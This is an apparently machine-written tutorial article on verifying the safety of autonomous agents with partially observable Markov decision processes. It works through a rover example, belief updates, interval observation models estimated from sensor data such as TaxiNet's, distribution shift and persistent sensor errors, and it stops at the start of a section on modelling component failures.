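# Verifying the safety of autonomous agents with noisy sensors and failing components, using partially observable Markov decision processes

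## What a POMDP is and what it means to verify one

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent whose actions have random outcomes and whose true state is visible only through imperfect observations. Engineers use it for robots, vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft that must act on noisy sensor readings when one of their parts may have just broken. Verifying such a model means proving or refuting a stated property of it, for example that the chance of running out of fuel is at most 5%. Karl Johan Åström described the framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed and named it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought it to artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). Their opening example is a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a T-junction for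 an L-junction. It can end up almost certain that it is in a north-east corner, but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

The verification methods developed separately. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces them to the 1980s, when computer scientists who wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct devised procedures for computing the probability that a program meets its specification. The technique, now called probabilistic model checking, computes whether a probabilistic model satisfies a precisely stated requirement. It has since been extended to POMDPs, which suit autonomous systems with unreliable sensors.

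### A rover on its way to base

A rover is four moves from its base and has 6 units of charge. It cannot read its charge gauge on the way. The motor is healthy when the rover sets out. At the start of each move, a healthy motor fails with probability 0.01, and a failed motor stays failed. A move uses 1 unit of charge with a healthy motor and 2 units with a failed one. After each move the rover reads a fault light, which is on with probability 0.9 if the motor has failed and with probability 0.05 if it has not.

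Before each move, the rover can drive or stop. If it stops, the trip ends and it waits where it is for recovery. The rover is stranded if, before reaching base, it has too little charge for its next move.

A POMDP with one exact number for every probability, as here, is a nominal model. (An interval POMDP gives some of the probabilities only as lying between two bounds.)

### From a Markov chain to a POMDP

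A Markov chain is the simplest model of random change. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state, which is called the Markov property. The rover's motor, taken by itself, is a Markov chain with two states, "healthy" and "failed". At each move, a healthy motor fails with probability 0.01 and stays healthy with probability 0.99. Once it has failed, it stays failed. The probability of a path through the chain is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, so the motor survives one move and fails at the next with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

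A state of the whole rover has to record the number of moves made, the charge left and the condition of the motor. Without all three, the Markov property would fail. For example, the motor's condition alone does not determine how much charge is left. If the rover always drives on, whatever the light shows, only 13 of these states can occur, and the trip can go in five ways.

| Motor fails at the start of | Probability | Charge after each move | Outcome |
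|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 0.0100 | 4, 2, 0 | Stranded one move from base |
| Move 2 | 0.0099 | 5, 3, 1 | Stranded one move from base |
| Move 3 | 0.0098 | 5, 4, 2, 0 | Reaches base with nothing left |
| Move 4 | 0.0097 | 5, 4, 3, 1 | Reaches base |
| Never | 0.9606 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | Reaches base |

If the motor fails at move 2, the rover has 1 unit of charge left for a last move that requires 2. A rover that always drives on is therefore stranded exactly when the motor fails at move 1 or move 2, which has probability 0.01 + 0.0099 = 0.0199. The accuracy of the fault light doesn't affect this probability, because this rover ignores the light.

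A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain with a set of actions, so the distribution over the next state depends on both the current state and the action. The probabilities describe what the environment does, while the choice of action stays open until somebody supplies a rule for it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, defines a Markov chain as an MDP with a single choice in every state.

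In an MDP the agent always sees the true state, as a rover with a working charge gauge would. After the first move the gauge would read 4 or 5. A reading of 4 could only mean a failed motor, so the rover could stop at once.

A POMDP takes that sight away. In the version that Kaelbling and her co-authors give, it has these components:

- S, a finite set of states. For the rover these are the combinations of moves made, charge and motor condition, together with a final state "stopped".
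- A, a finite set of actions: drive and stop.
- T, the transition function, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The failure probability of 0.01 and the charge costs enter here.
- Z, a finite set of observations: light on and light off.
- O, the observation model, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. For the rover this is a table with 0.9 and 0.1 in the row for a failed motor and 0.05 and 0.95 in the row for a healthy one.

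A POMDP also includes either one known starting state or a probability distribution over several. In planning, each action in each state also has a reward, and the goal is to find the behaviour that earns the most. A safety question requires a set of unsafe states, here those in which the rover is stranded, but doesn't require rewards.

Papers on model checking often define the observation as a deterministic function of the state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) uses this definition and notes that it is no less general, because any model with random observations can be converted to this form, though the resulting model is polynomially larger. For the rover, the conversion adds the sensor reading to the state. The state "one move made, 5 units left, motor healthy" splits into one state with the light on and another with the light off, and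 the probabilities of transitions into them are multiplied by 0.05 and 0.95 respectively.

How much an agent loses by not seeing the full state depends on whether it can reconstruct that state from its past actions and observations. Volk and colleagues give an example from a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. With the trees in view, the best strategy wins with probability 0.631. Hiding the trees does not change this probability, because a player can count the fruit already picked. In a second version, another player steals some fruit at random before the game begins, and the best strategy wins with probability 0.666 if the trees are visible and 0.660 if they are hidden. Similarly, the rover's missing gauge would do no harm if the motor could not fail, because the rover could work out its charge by counting moves. The charge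 is uncertain only because the motor can fail at random and the light is unreliable.

### The belief and how to update it

The agent has to act on its history, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. The history grows without limit, but the belief b summarizes it more compactly. The belief is the probability distribution over true states given the history, so b(s) is the probability that the state is s. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, the history adds no further information about the present state.

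Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o. The new belief in a state s′ is the probability of s′ given all three, and Bayes' rule turns it around:

b′(s′) = Pr(s′ | o, a, b) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The first factor on the right is the chance of the observation if s′ is the true state. Once s′ is fixed, the old belief makes no difference to the reading, so this factor is simply O(s′, a, o) from the observation model. The second factor is the chance of arriving in s′ at all. It adds up the ways of getting there, each weighted by the old belief in its starting point: Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s). Putting both in gives the belief update:

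b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the overall probability of the observation. It equals the sum of the numerators over all s′, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

The belief update for the rover's motor has two steps. Let b be the current belief that the motor has failed. Another move raises this belief to p = b + 0.01 × (1 − b), because a healthy motor may fail during the move. If the light then comes on, the belief becomes 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

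At the start b = 0, so p = 0.01. If the light turns on after the first move, the probability that the motor has failed rises to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 0.154. This is low even though the light catches nine failures in ten, because healthy motors are far more common than failed ones. In 10,000 first moves, about 100 motors fail and 90 of them turn the light on, while the 9,900 healthy motors produce 495 false alarms.

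The second move raises the belief from 0.154 to p = 0.162, and a second light in a row raises it to 0.146 / (0.146 + 0.042) = 0.777. If the light had stayed off after the second move, the belief would have dropped to 0.020.

The full belief also covers the charge. After the light comes on twice in a row, the belief assigns probability 0.2228 to 4 units of charge and a healthy motor, 0.0405 to 3 units and a motor that failed at move 2, and 0.7367 to 2 units and a motor that failed at move 1. Either failure leaves the rover stranded if it drives on, so its chance of being stranded is now 0.777. The earlier figure of 0.0199 is the chance before the trip begins, averaged over everything the light might show, while 0.777 applies only to the roughly 1.1% of trips in which the light comes on after both of the first two moves.

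If the rover acted only on the most probable state, it would treat a failure risk of 15% as zero after one light, because the most probable state is still a healthy motor. Kaelbling and colleagues argue for keeping the whole distribution because an agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account and may do well to spend effort on finding out more. A POMDP makes no formal distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Each of the rover's moves does both, since it uses charge and brings a new reading of the light.

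### Policies and finite-state controllers

A policy is the rule that picks the next action from the history or from the belief. In a POMDP it may use only what the agent has seen, so if two paths through the states produce the same observations and actions, the policy must choose the same next action on both. This restriction is the only formal difference from a policy in an MDP.

One consequence of partial observability is that memory becomes necessary. In an example from Kwiatkowska and her co-authors, a robot must cross a small grid to a goal without entering a hazard, but it cannot tell two of the cells apart. A rule that uses only the latest observation must prescribe the same thing in both cells, and every such rule has zero probability of success. With memory, the robot can move east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the second of the two cells, and then turn south.

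A finite-state controller is a policy with a finite set of memory states, called nodes. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) specifies it by its nodes, an initial node, and two tables. Given the current node and the latest observation, one table gives the action and the other gives the next node.

A rover that stops when the light is on twice in a row needs a controller with only two nodes, "clear" and "warned". The controller starts in "clear" and drives. Whenever the light is off, it goes to "clear" and keeps driving. If the light is on in "clear", it goes to "warned" and keeps driving. If the light is on in "warned", it stops.

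The same behaviour can be described using the belief, with the rover stopping as soon as its belief in failure exceeds one half. The two rules agree on a four-move trip because an isolated light never raises the belief above 0.36, while two in a row always raise it above 0.77. The controller is more practical because the rover only has to look up a table, without calculating probabilities. Its advantage is even greater for analysis, because its value can be computed by solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair of a node and a state. Hansen (1998) notes in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* that there is no known way to compute a policy's value directly when the policy is represented by dividing the belief space into regions and assigning an action to each.

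### What it means to verify a POMDP

A typical safety requirement for the rover is that the probability of being stranded is at most λ, called the safety threshold. The POMDP alone does not determine this probability, which also depends on the policy. A verification question must therefore specify which policies it covers.

Verification is easiest when the policy is given. Once a finite-state controller fixes every action, the POMDP and the controller together form an ordinary Markov chain whose states are pairs of a POMDP state and a controller node. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a model checker can compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state in that chain in time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. The table of five trips above shows such a calculation for the one-node controller that always drives, which meets the requirement for λ = 0.05 and violates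 it for λ = 0.01.

A stronger claim is that the requirement holds under every policy, which is what Kwiatkowska and her co-authors mean by verification in their 2022 survey. This is the right claim to check when nobody has decided how the agent will act, or when an adversary makes the choices. In the rover example, stopping can prevent the rover from getting stranded and never causes it, so always driving on has the highest risk of stranding, and no policy strands the rover with probability above 0.0199.

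The opposite task, called synthesis, is to find some policy that meets the requirement. If the requirement covers only stranding, this is trivial, since a rover that stops before its first move is never stranded, though it also never gets home. Useful requirements therefore tend to combine a danger with a goal, such as a minimum probability of reaching base without being stranded. Here the highest probability any policy can achieve is 0.9801, which the rover reaches by always driving on. That policy also carries the highest risk of stranding, so a designer who cares about both getting home and avoiding stranding has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

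Searching for a rule is much harder than checking one. In the rover example, the number of possible rules grows quickly with the length of the trip. With one move left, there are two rules, drive and stop. With more moves left, a rule either stops now, or drives and then follows one rule for the rest of the trip if the light is on and another if it is off. If N(n) is the number of rules for n moves, then N(n) = 1 + N(n − 1)². This gives 677 rules for the four-move trip and about 2 × 10⁴⁵ for an eight-move trip. When the number of moves has no limit, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every POMDP.

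Simulation instead runs the model, or the real software, many times with random outcomes and counts the failures. *Probabilistic Model Checking* describes a form of this called statistical model checking, which gives a statistical guarantee of the estimate's accuracy and works best on models with no open choices and a limited time span. The rover that always drives on is such a model. In 10,000 simulated trips, about 199 would end in stranding, and the estimated probability of stranding would usually fall between 0.017 and 0.023, which is precise enough to compare with a threshold of 0.05. With only 100 trips, there is a 13% chance of seeing no strandings.

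Passing every test does not show that failure is impossible or even very rare. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes simulation-based testing as scalable but non-exhaustive, and formal verification as exhaustive but less scalable. Engineers can also use a simulator to search for violations, which is called falsification. Finding a violation shows that the model does not meet the requirement, but failing to find one does not prove that it does.

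This matters most for rare combinations of circumstances. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a case involving three functions of an autonomous vehicle. A planner set the path. A safety system braked hard when the vehicle strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle. A steering controller limited the rate of turn at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the vehicle drift off its path, the safety system braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each function was simple by itself, and the fault appeared only for certain parameter values.

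Verification covers all such combinations that are in the model. A verification method is sound if it never declares a system safe when it is unsafe under the model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that provable guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system. The figure of 0.0199, for example, follows from a failure probability of 0.01 per move. If the real motor fails with probability 0.02 per move, the rover that always drives on is stranded with probability 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, about twice as often, even though the proof for the nominal model is still correct.

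## Modelling a noisy sensor

The rover's fault light has two readings, so its observation model is a table of just four probabilities. A finite set of tests can only estimate these probabilities. Many autonomous systems use a camera and a neural network instead of a simple light, which makes it less obvious what the table should contain.

### From a camera image to a table

A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, so no table could list the probability of every possible image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating the camera and the network behind it as one device, whose reading is the network's output. The paper studies TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from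 the line and its heading from each image. The paper groups positions into five bands (centre, inner left, outer left, inner right and outer right) and headings into three (straight, left and right), which gives 15 possible true states and 15 possible readings.

The network always gives the same output for the same image. Its reading in a given state is still random, because the same position can produce many different images, depending on the light, the weather and the condition of the camera. The observation model adds up the probabilities of all the images that lead to the same reading:

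O(s, o) = Pr(the network outputs o | the true state is s)

The action doesn't affect the reading here, so O needs only two arguments. The table's size doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has, and engineers can estimate the table's entries by running the network without examining its internals. TaxiNet's controller steers using only the latest reading, so the table, the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion form a Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse.

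An image classifier often outputs a probability for every state, which a table of final answers leaves out. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities directly in the belief update. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image z in state s is proportional to f(s | z) / Pr(s), where f(s | z) is the classifier's probability for s and Pr(s) is the share of s in its training data. The remaining factor is the same for every state, so it cancels when the beliefs are scaled to add up to 1. This method works for any number of distinct images, but a classifier can be confidently wrong, so the paper also quantifies the classifier's uncertainty.

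### Estimating the table from labelled data

To fill in a table, engineers collect readings for which they know the true state. They build a confusion matrix by counting how often each state produced each reading, then divide each row by its total. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this with 11,108 taxiway images and got the following results for the heading.

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
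|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0.000) |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

TaxiNet's overall accuracy is 70%, but it recognises a left heading 96% of the time and a right heading only about half the time, possibly because of the camera's position.

Some positions have far fewer images than others. The centre band has 4,084, but the outer left band has only 398. The network is also much less accurate at the edge. It places an aircraft in the outer left band correctly 25% of the time and mistakes it for one on the centre line 38% of the time. The paper attributes the network's better performance at the centre to training mainly on aircraft that were following the line. Both the shortage of images and the poor accuracy are problems for a safety analysis, because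 a single wrong steering command at the edge can take the aircraft off the taxiway.

The rover has the same problem, but more severely. If it always drives on, an average trip produces 3.9 readings with a healthy motor and 0.079 with a failed one. Collecting 100 failed-motor readings would therefore take about 1,260 trips, and about 25 of those trips would leave the rover stranded. Engineers would do better to fit broken motors and test the light in a workshop, though they would then have to assume that the light responds to these motors as it would to one that breaks in the field.

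Some entries have no observed cases. None of the 398 outer left images led to a reading on the right of the line, so the estimated probability of this mistake is 0, and a model checker would treat it as impossible. Other models built from test data have similar problems with unseen events. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models a warehouse vehicle that moves between situations such as "human present" or "passing through a door". The paper excludes every situation that did not occur in testing and acknowledges that this may omit rare but safety-critical ones.

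### Putting bounds on each entry

A confidence interval shows how much the data leave open. Suppose engineers have n labelled readings for state s, and k of them are o. The Clopper–Pearson interval, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, consists of the probabilities that are reasonably compatible with this count:

- The lower bound is the probability at which k or more such readings out of n would occur with a chance of only α/2.
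- The upper bound is the probability at which k or fewer would occur with a chance of only α/2.

Here α is the risk of error that the engineers accept, for example 0.05. If they repeated the whole experiment many times, the interval would miss the true probability in at most a fraction α of cases, whatever the sample size. Statistical software computes both bounds as quantiles of a beta distribution:

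O⁻(s, o) = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

O⁺(s, o) = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

When k = 0, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). When k = n, the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is (α/2)^(1/n). For example, if the rover's light comes on for all 20 of the failed motors tested, its detection rate could be as low as 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) prefer this interval to the narrower Wilson interval, which can fall short of its stated confidence in finite samples, especially when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

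A belief update uses many entries, so all of their intervals have to contain the true values at once. If the table has m entries, engineers can give each interval an error risk of α/m. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses its true value is then at most the sum of these risks, α, even if the errors in different entries are related. So with probability at least 1 − α over the random choice of test data, the whole true table lies within the bounds.

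The correction widens the intervals only moderately. Scarbro and Mangal's version of TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 readings, so its table has 256 entries, and an overall risk of 0.05 leaves about 0.0002 for each. With plenty of data, each interval is then about 1.9 times as wide as it would be with a risk of 0.05 for that entry alone. Assuming that the errors are independent would hardly narrow the intervals, because it would raise the risk allowed per entry only from 0.000195 to 0.000200.

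More data narrow the range in which each probability may lie. The table for TaxiNet's five position bands has 25 entries, so an overall risk of 0.05 that any range misses the true probability leaves 0.002 for each entry. With 4,084 images of the centre band, the probability of a correct reading there lies between about 0.82 and 0.86. With only 398 images of the outer left band, it lies between about 0.19 and 0.33. A mistake that never occurred in these images may still have a probability of up to 0.0017 in the centre band and 0.017 in the outer left band.

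Accounting for this uncertainty in a result about the whole system is harder. Păsăreanu and colleagues needed less than 0.1 seconds to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps when they treated their estimates as exact. For a confidence interval on that probability, their tool could handle only 4 steps within two hours. They also left out transitions that had never occurred in the data, so this analysis still treated unseen mistakes as impossible.

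### The interval POMDP

In Scarbro and Mangal's definition, an interval POMDP has the usual states, actions, observations and transition function, but two tables of bounds, O⁻ and O⁺, in place of the single observation model. A table O is admissible if

O⁻(s, o) ≤ O(s, o) ≤ O⁺(s, o) for every s and o, and Σₒ O(s, o) = 1 for every s.

An interval POMDP therefore represents a set of ordinary POMDPs, one for each admissible table. Other versions also bound the transition probabilities.

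Each row must add up to 1, which can narrow the bounds. In an example from Scarbro and Mangal, a sensor has two readings. In one state, the first has probability between 0.65 and 0.95 and the second between 0.10 and 0.30, so the first reading's probability must lie between 0.70 and 0.90.

Suppose engineers test the rover's light on 100 failed motors and 1,000 healthy ones, and it comes on for 90 of the failed motors and 50 of the healthy ones. With α = 0.05 for each interval, the detection rate lies between 0.824 and 0.951 and the false-alarm rate between 0.037 and 0.065. The union bound gives at least 90% confidence that both intervals contain the true rates. If the motor's failure rate is exactly 0.01 and the light comes on after the first move, the belief in failure is between 0.113 and 0.205, compared with 0.154 under the nominal model.

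The range grows quickly with wider intervals. Let the failure rate lie in [0.005, 0.03], the detection rate in [0.7, 0.95] and the false-alarm rate in [0.02, 0.10]. The belief in failure after one light is lowest when failures are rare, detection is poor and false alarms are common:

0.005 × 0.7 / (0.005 × 0.7 + 0.995 × 0.10) = 0.034

It is highest at the opposite ends of the three intervals:

0.03 × 0.95 / (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.02) = 0.595

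After a second light in a row, the belief in failure can be anywhere between 0.220 and 0.987, depending on which admissible model is used. A rover that stops when this belief exceeds one half would stop after the first light under one admissible model, but would still be driving after the second under another.

Tests with healthy motors, which are easy to obtain, would narrow the range of the belief in failure after one light more than further tests with broken motors. If the other two rates keep their nominal values, this belief ranges from 0.083 to 0.313 over the false-alarm interval, but only from 0.124 to 0.161 over the detection-rate interval. The failure-rate interval gives the widest range, from 0.083 to 0.358. The detection rate matters more when the light stays off, since the belief in failure is then 0.0032 with a detection rate of 0.7 and 0.0005 with one of 0.95.

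The intervals can also change whether a rover meets its safety requirement. The rover that always drives on meets a safety threshold of 0.05 in the nominal model. With a failure rate of 0.03, however, it is stranded with probability 1 − 0.97² = 0.0591, so it exceeds the threshold in at least one admissible model. The requirement should separately specify whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed during a trip or may change from step to step.

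### A new policy and a changed sensor

Even a table estimated from plenty of data can be unreliable in use, and Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two reasons. In a control-based shift, the agent visits different states because it follows a different policy from the one used to collect the data. In a deployment shift, the reading probabilities themselves change.

TaxiNet shows how a control-based shift works. It identifies the position band correctly in 62% of the test images, an average over the five bands weighted by the number of images in each. If a new controller made the aircraft weave and spend equal time in every band, the average would fall to 50%, although no entry in the table had changed. The belief update would remain correct because it uses the separate probabilities for each state, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals would also remain correct.

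Conformal prediction, another common way of expressing uncertainty, is more exposed to this shift. It replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible states, large enough to contain the true one with, say, 95% probability. Engineers choose the size of the sets using a calibration dataset, and the 95% is an average over the mix of states in that dataset. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that calibration data and new data are equally likely to appear in any order. A policy that spends more time in the states where the network is weak violates this condition, and the sets may then miss the true state more than 5% of the time. Scarbro and Mangal point out that corrections exist for some kinds of shift. Even with these corrections, conformal prediction gives sets of states, whereas a belief update needs bounds on O(s, o).

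Deployment shift is more dangerous for the intervals. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet got the heading right in 964 bright images and mistook it for a heading to one side in 44. In the dark images, it was right in 499 and made the same mistake in 621.

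Intervals cover a deployment shift only if the new probabilities still lie within the bounds. Scarbro and Mangal present the intervals as partial protection against such shifts, but the width of a Clopper–Pearson interval depends on the number of tests, not on how much conditions may change. More data from bright days would narrow the intervals and make them less likely to contain the probabilities for dark days.

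The two kinds of shift can also overlap. A state in a finite model often covers a range of real situations, such as all distances between 30 and 40 metres. If a new policy spends more time near 40 metres, the reading probabilities for that state change, even though the sensor works as before.

### Sensors whose accuracy varies within a state

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu et al., 2025) addresses the problem that detection probability can vary within a single model state. Its simplified example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The probability that the car detects the obstacle follows a logistic curve, rising from 18% at 50 metres to 50% at 35 metres. Within a state that covers distances from 30 to 40 metres, the probability ranges from 62% at the near end to 38% at the far end. A large dataset spread evenly over this state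 would produce a narrow interval around 50%, which would contain the average detection probability but not the probability at either end.

Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the range of distances into bins, each of which becomes a state.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, with a union bound over the bins.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the whole dataset, measure how much it changes across each bin, and extend that bin's interval by this amount at both ends.

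Wider bins each contain more data, which narrows the intervals in step 2, and they make the model smaller and faster to check, but they need a larger extension in step 3. The resulting model has been proved conservative with the chosen confidence, meaning that the true probability of a safe stop lies within the range the model checker computes. The proof assumes that each extension is at least as large as the true variation within its bin, which the fitted curve cannot guarantee.

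They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. To build the models, they drove towards a parked car 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 labelled images. To measure how safe the braking system really was, they then ran it 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. 330 of these runs ended in a crash, which puts the true probability of a crash between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence.

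The full method's range contained the corresponding range for the true safety probability at every bin width tested. Without step 3, it did so only for narrow bins. Results from models built from single estimates, with no intervals, never contained the true value. The test was fairly demanding because the braking runs followed a different policy from the runs that supplied the images. However, the full method's ranges became very wide when the bins were large, as they did in the simplified example.

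### Testing a fitted model in a new environment

These intervals alone cannot show whether a model still holds after the system moves to a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) verify a model and also test whether it still holds. They first build an interval model from data and use a model checker to find a lower bound on the probability of success. They then collect labelled readings in the new environment and calculate how likely the new reading probabilities are to lie within the old intervals.

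Peper and colleagues use Bayesian inference to calculate a conformance confidence for each state separately. They first treat every possible row of the table as equally likely, then update this distribution with the new counts, which gives a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts plus one. They draw many random rows from it, and the conformance confidence is the fraction that lie within the intervals.

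For the rover's light, this calculation needs no random draws. Suppose the model allows a detection rate between 0.7 and 0.95, and engineers at a colder site test the light on 20 failed motors. If it comes on 18 times, the probability that the detection rate is still within the interval is 0.89. If it comes on 12 times, the probability is 0.15. Without any tests it would be 0.25, the width of the interval. A low value can therefore mean that the sensor has changed or that nobody has tested it enough.

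A large model usually has some states with very few new data, and these would mostly determine the lowest confidence over all states. Peper and colleagues therefore report the median confidence. This makes the test more stable but makes a good result weaker evidence, because the median can stay high when the sensor has changed in almost half of the states. If low sun blinded a camera in one corner of the site, the median might not change at all.

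Their main experiment is a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier and receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. They divided the area into 576 square tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the farthest starting point, the model checker guaranteed success with probability at least 0.69. For the test of new environments they collected 1,000 runs in each of 14 cases:

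| Environment | Cases | Success rate in simulation | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 4 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Constant error of 2.45 to 3.00 added to the estimates | 10 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 |

The separation is perfect, but the shifts are large. Peper and colleagues left out errors between 0 and 2.45 because they could not say with confidence whether these environments were inside or outside the model. How the test responds to a moderate shift is therefore unknown. Engineers would need the test most for such shifts, because an agent that fails half the time is easy to notice without it.

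Demanding more confidence in the original data makes the intervals wider. A new environment is then more likely to fit within them, but the model checker can only guarantee a lower probability of success. Tile size affects the guarantee even more. In a separate comparison, reducing the tiles' side length from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998.

Peper and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car that must climb a hill and estimates its position from noisy images. The model had 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions. They report a guaranteed success probability of 0.9991, but this figure is for a car that is already close to the top and moving at or near full speed. They name scalability as the method's most obvious limitation.

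### When errors persist

The belief update multiplies by O(s, o) for every reading. This is correct only if the sensor's errors at successive steps are independent given the true states. For a motor whose condition is known, a false alarm at one step must not make another more likely at the next. Many real causes of error, such as fog, a dirty lens or a short circuit, last much longer than one step.

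Suppose the rover's light has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 because a short circuit keeps it on throughout 5% of trips, while on all other trips it never comes on for a healthy motor. The overall detection rate is still 0.9. Any single reading then has the same probabilities as before, and engineers who tested the light once per trip would get the same table. After one light, the belief in failure is still 0.154. After two lights in a row, the independent model gives 0.777, but the correct value is now 0.149. The second light adds almost no information, because a short circuit that caused the first would also cause the second. A rover that stops after two lights would stop at this point on 5.8% of trips, instead of the 1.1% expected under the independent model, and its motor would usually be healthy.

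Persistent misses are more dangerous than independent ones. If errors are independent, the light fails to show a broken motor on two readings in a row with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the misses occur because one light in ten has a dead bulb, the probability is 0.1, and further readings do not reduce it.

Clopper–Pearson intervals also assume independent samples. The 181,000 images in the braking study came from 500 drives and were taken roughly a tenth of a second apart. Neighbouring images show nearly the same scene, so they contain less information than the same number of independent images would, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

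A safeguard that relies on repeated readings can fail for the same reason. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check to TaxiNet that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1% of the test images, and the heading accuracy on these was 76%, up from 70%. After a rejection the camera takes another image, and the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, but in fog the check might reject every image.

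To measure how much persistence matters for the taxiing aircraft, Watson and colleagues computed the probability that it strays too far from the line within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts on the line and pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
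| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the result of using a single table estimated from all the images. This overstates the risk on a bright day tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. The model would therefore satisfy a requirement that the risk be at most 0.35, even though an aircraft taxiing in the dark would violate it.

To remedy this, they estimate a separate table for each lighting condition and analyse sequences of conditions. They also derive a bound on the probability of error for unpredictable sequences. Suppose that, under every condition and for every starting distribution in a certain set, the probability of error during one stretch of the journey is at most ε. Suppose also that the aircraft's distribution at the end of the stretch, given that no error occurred, is in the same set. Then the probability of error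 over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the sequence of conditions.

A POMDP can represent a lasting condition by making it part of the state. For the rover, adding "short circuit" or "no short circuit" to each state would double the number of states, and the belief would cover both the motor and the light. Given this larger state, the errors are independent again, and the belief update gives the correct 0.149 after two lights. However, filling in the larger table requires labelled readings for every combination of motor and light conditions, and a failed motor and a short circuit would occur together at the start of only about one trip in 2,000.

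## Modelling a sudden component failure

The rover's motor has a very simple failure model in which it breaks with a fixed probability and from then on uses twice as much charge. Real vehicles have many parts that can break, and engineers may not know how likely a particular kind of damage is or how the vehicle would handle afterwards. The four main ways to model a breakage differ in how much the engineers have to know in advance.

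| Way of modelling | What engineers must supply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden health variable | Each failure, its probability and the dynamics after it | The number of states multiplies with every component |
| Wider transition intervals | Bounds that contain both healthy and damaged behaviour | The model forgets that a broken part stays broken |
| Multi-environment POMDP | A full model for each damage pattern, but no probabilities for the patterns | Computing time grows steeply, and the pattern cannot change during the mission |
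| Unknown map to explore | How similar manoeuvres are related | Exploring can itself cause a crash |

### A hidden health variable

A health variable makes a component's condition part of the state. The agent cannot see this variable, so its belief covers it along with the rest of the state. Engineers have to supply the probability of failure at each step, the dynamics after a failure and the sensor readings a failure produces. For example, the rover's motor fails with probability 0.01 per move, a failed motor uses 2 units per move, and the light detects the failure with probability 0.9.

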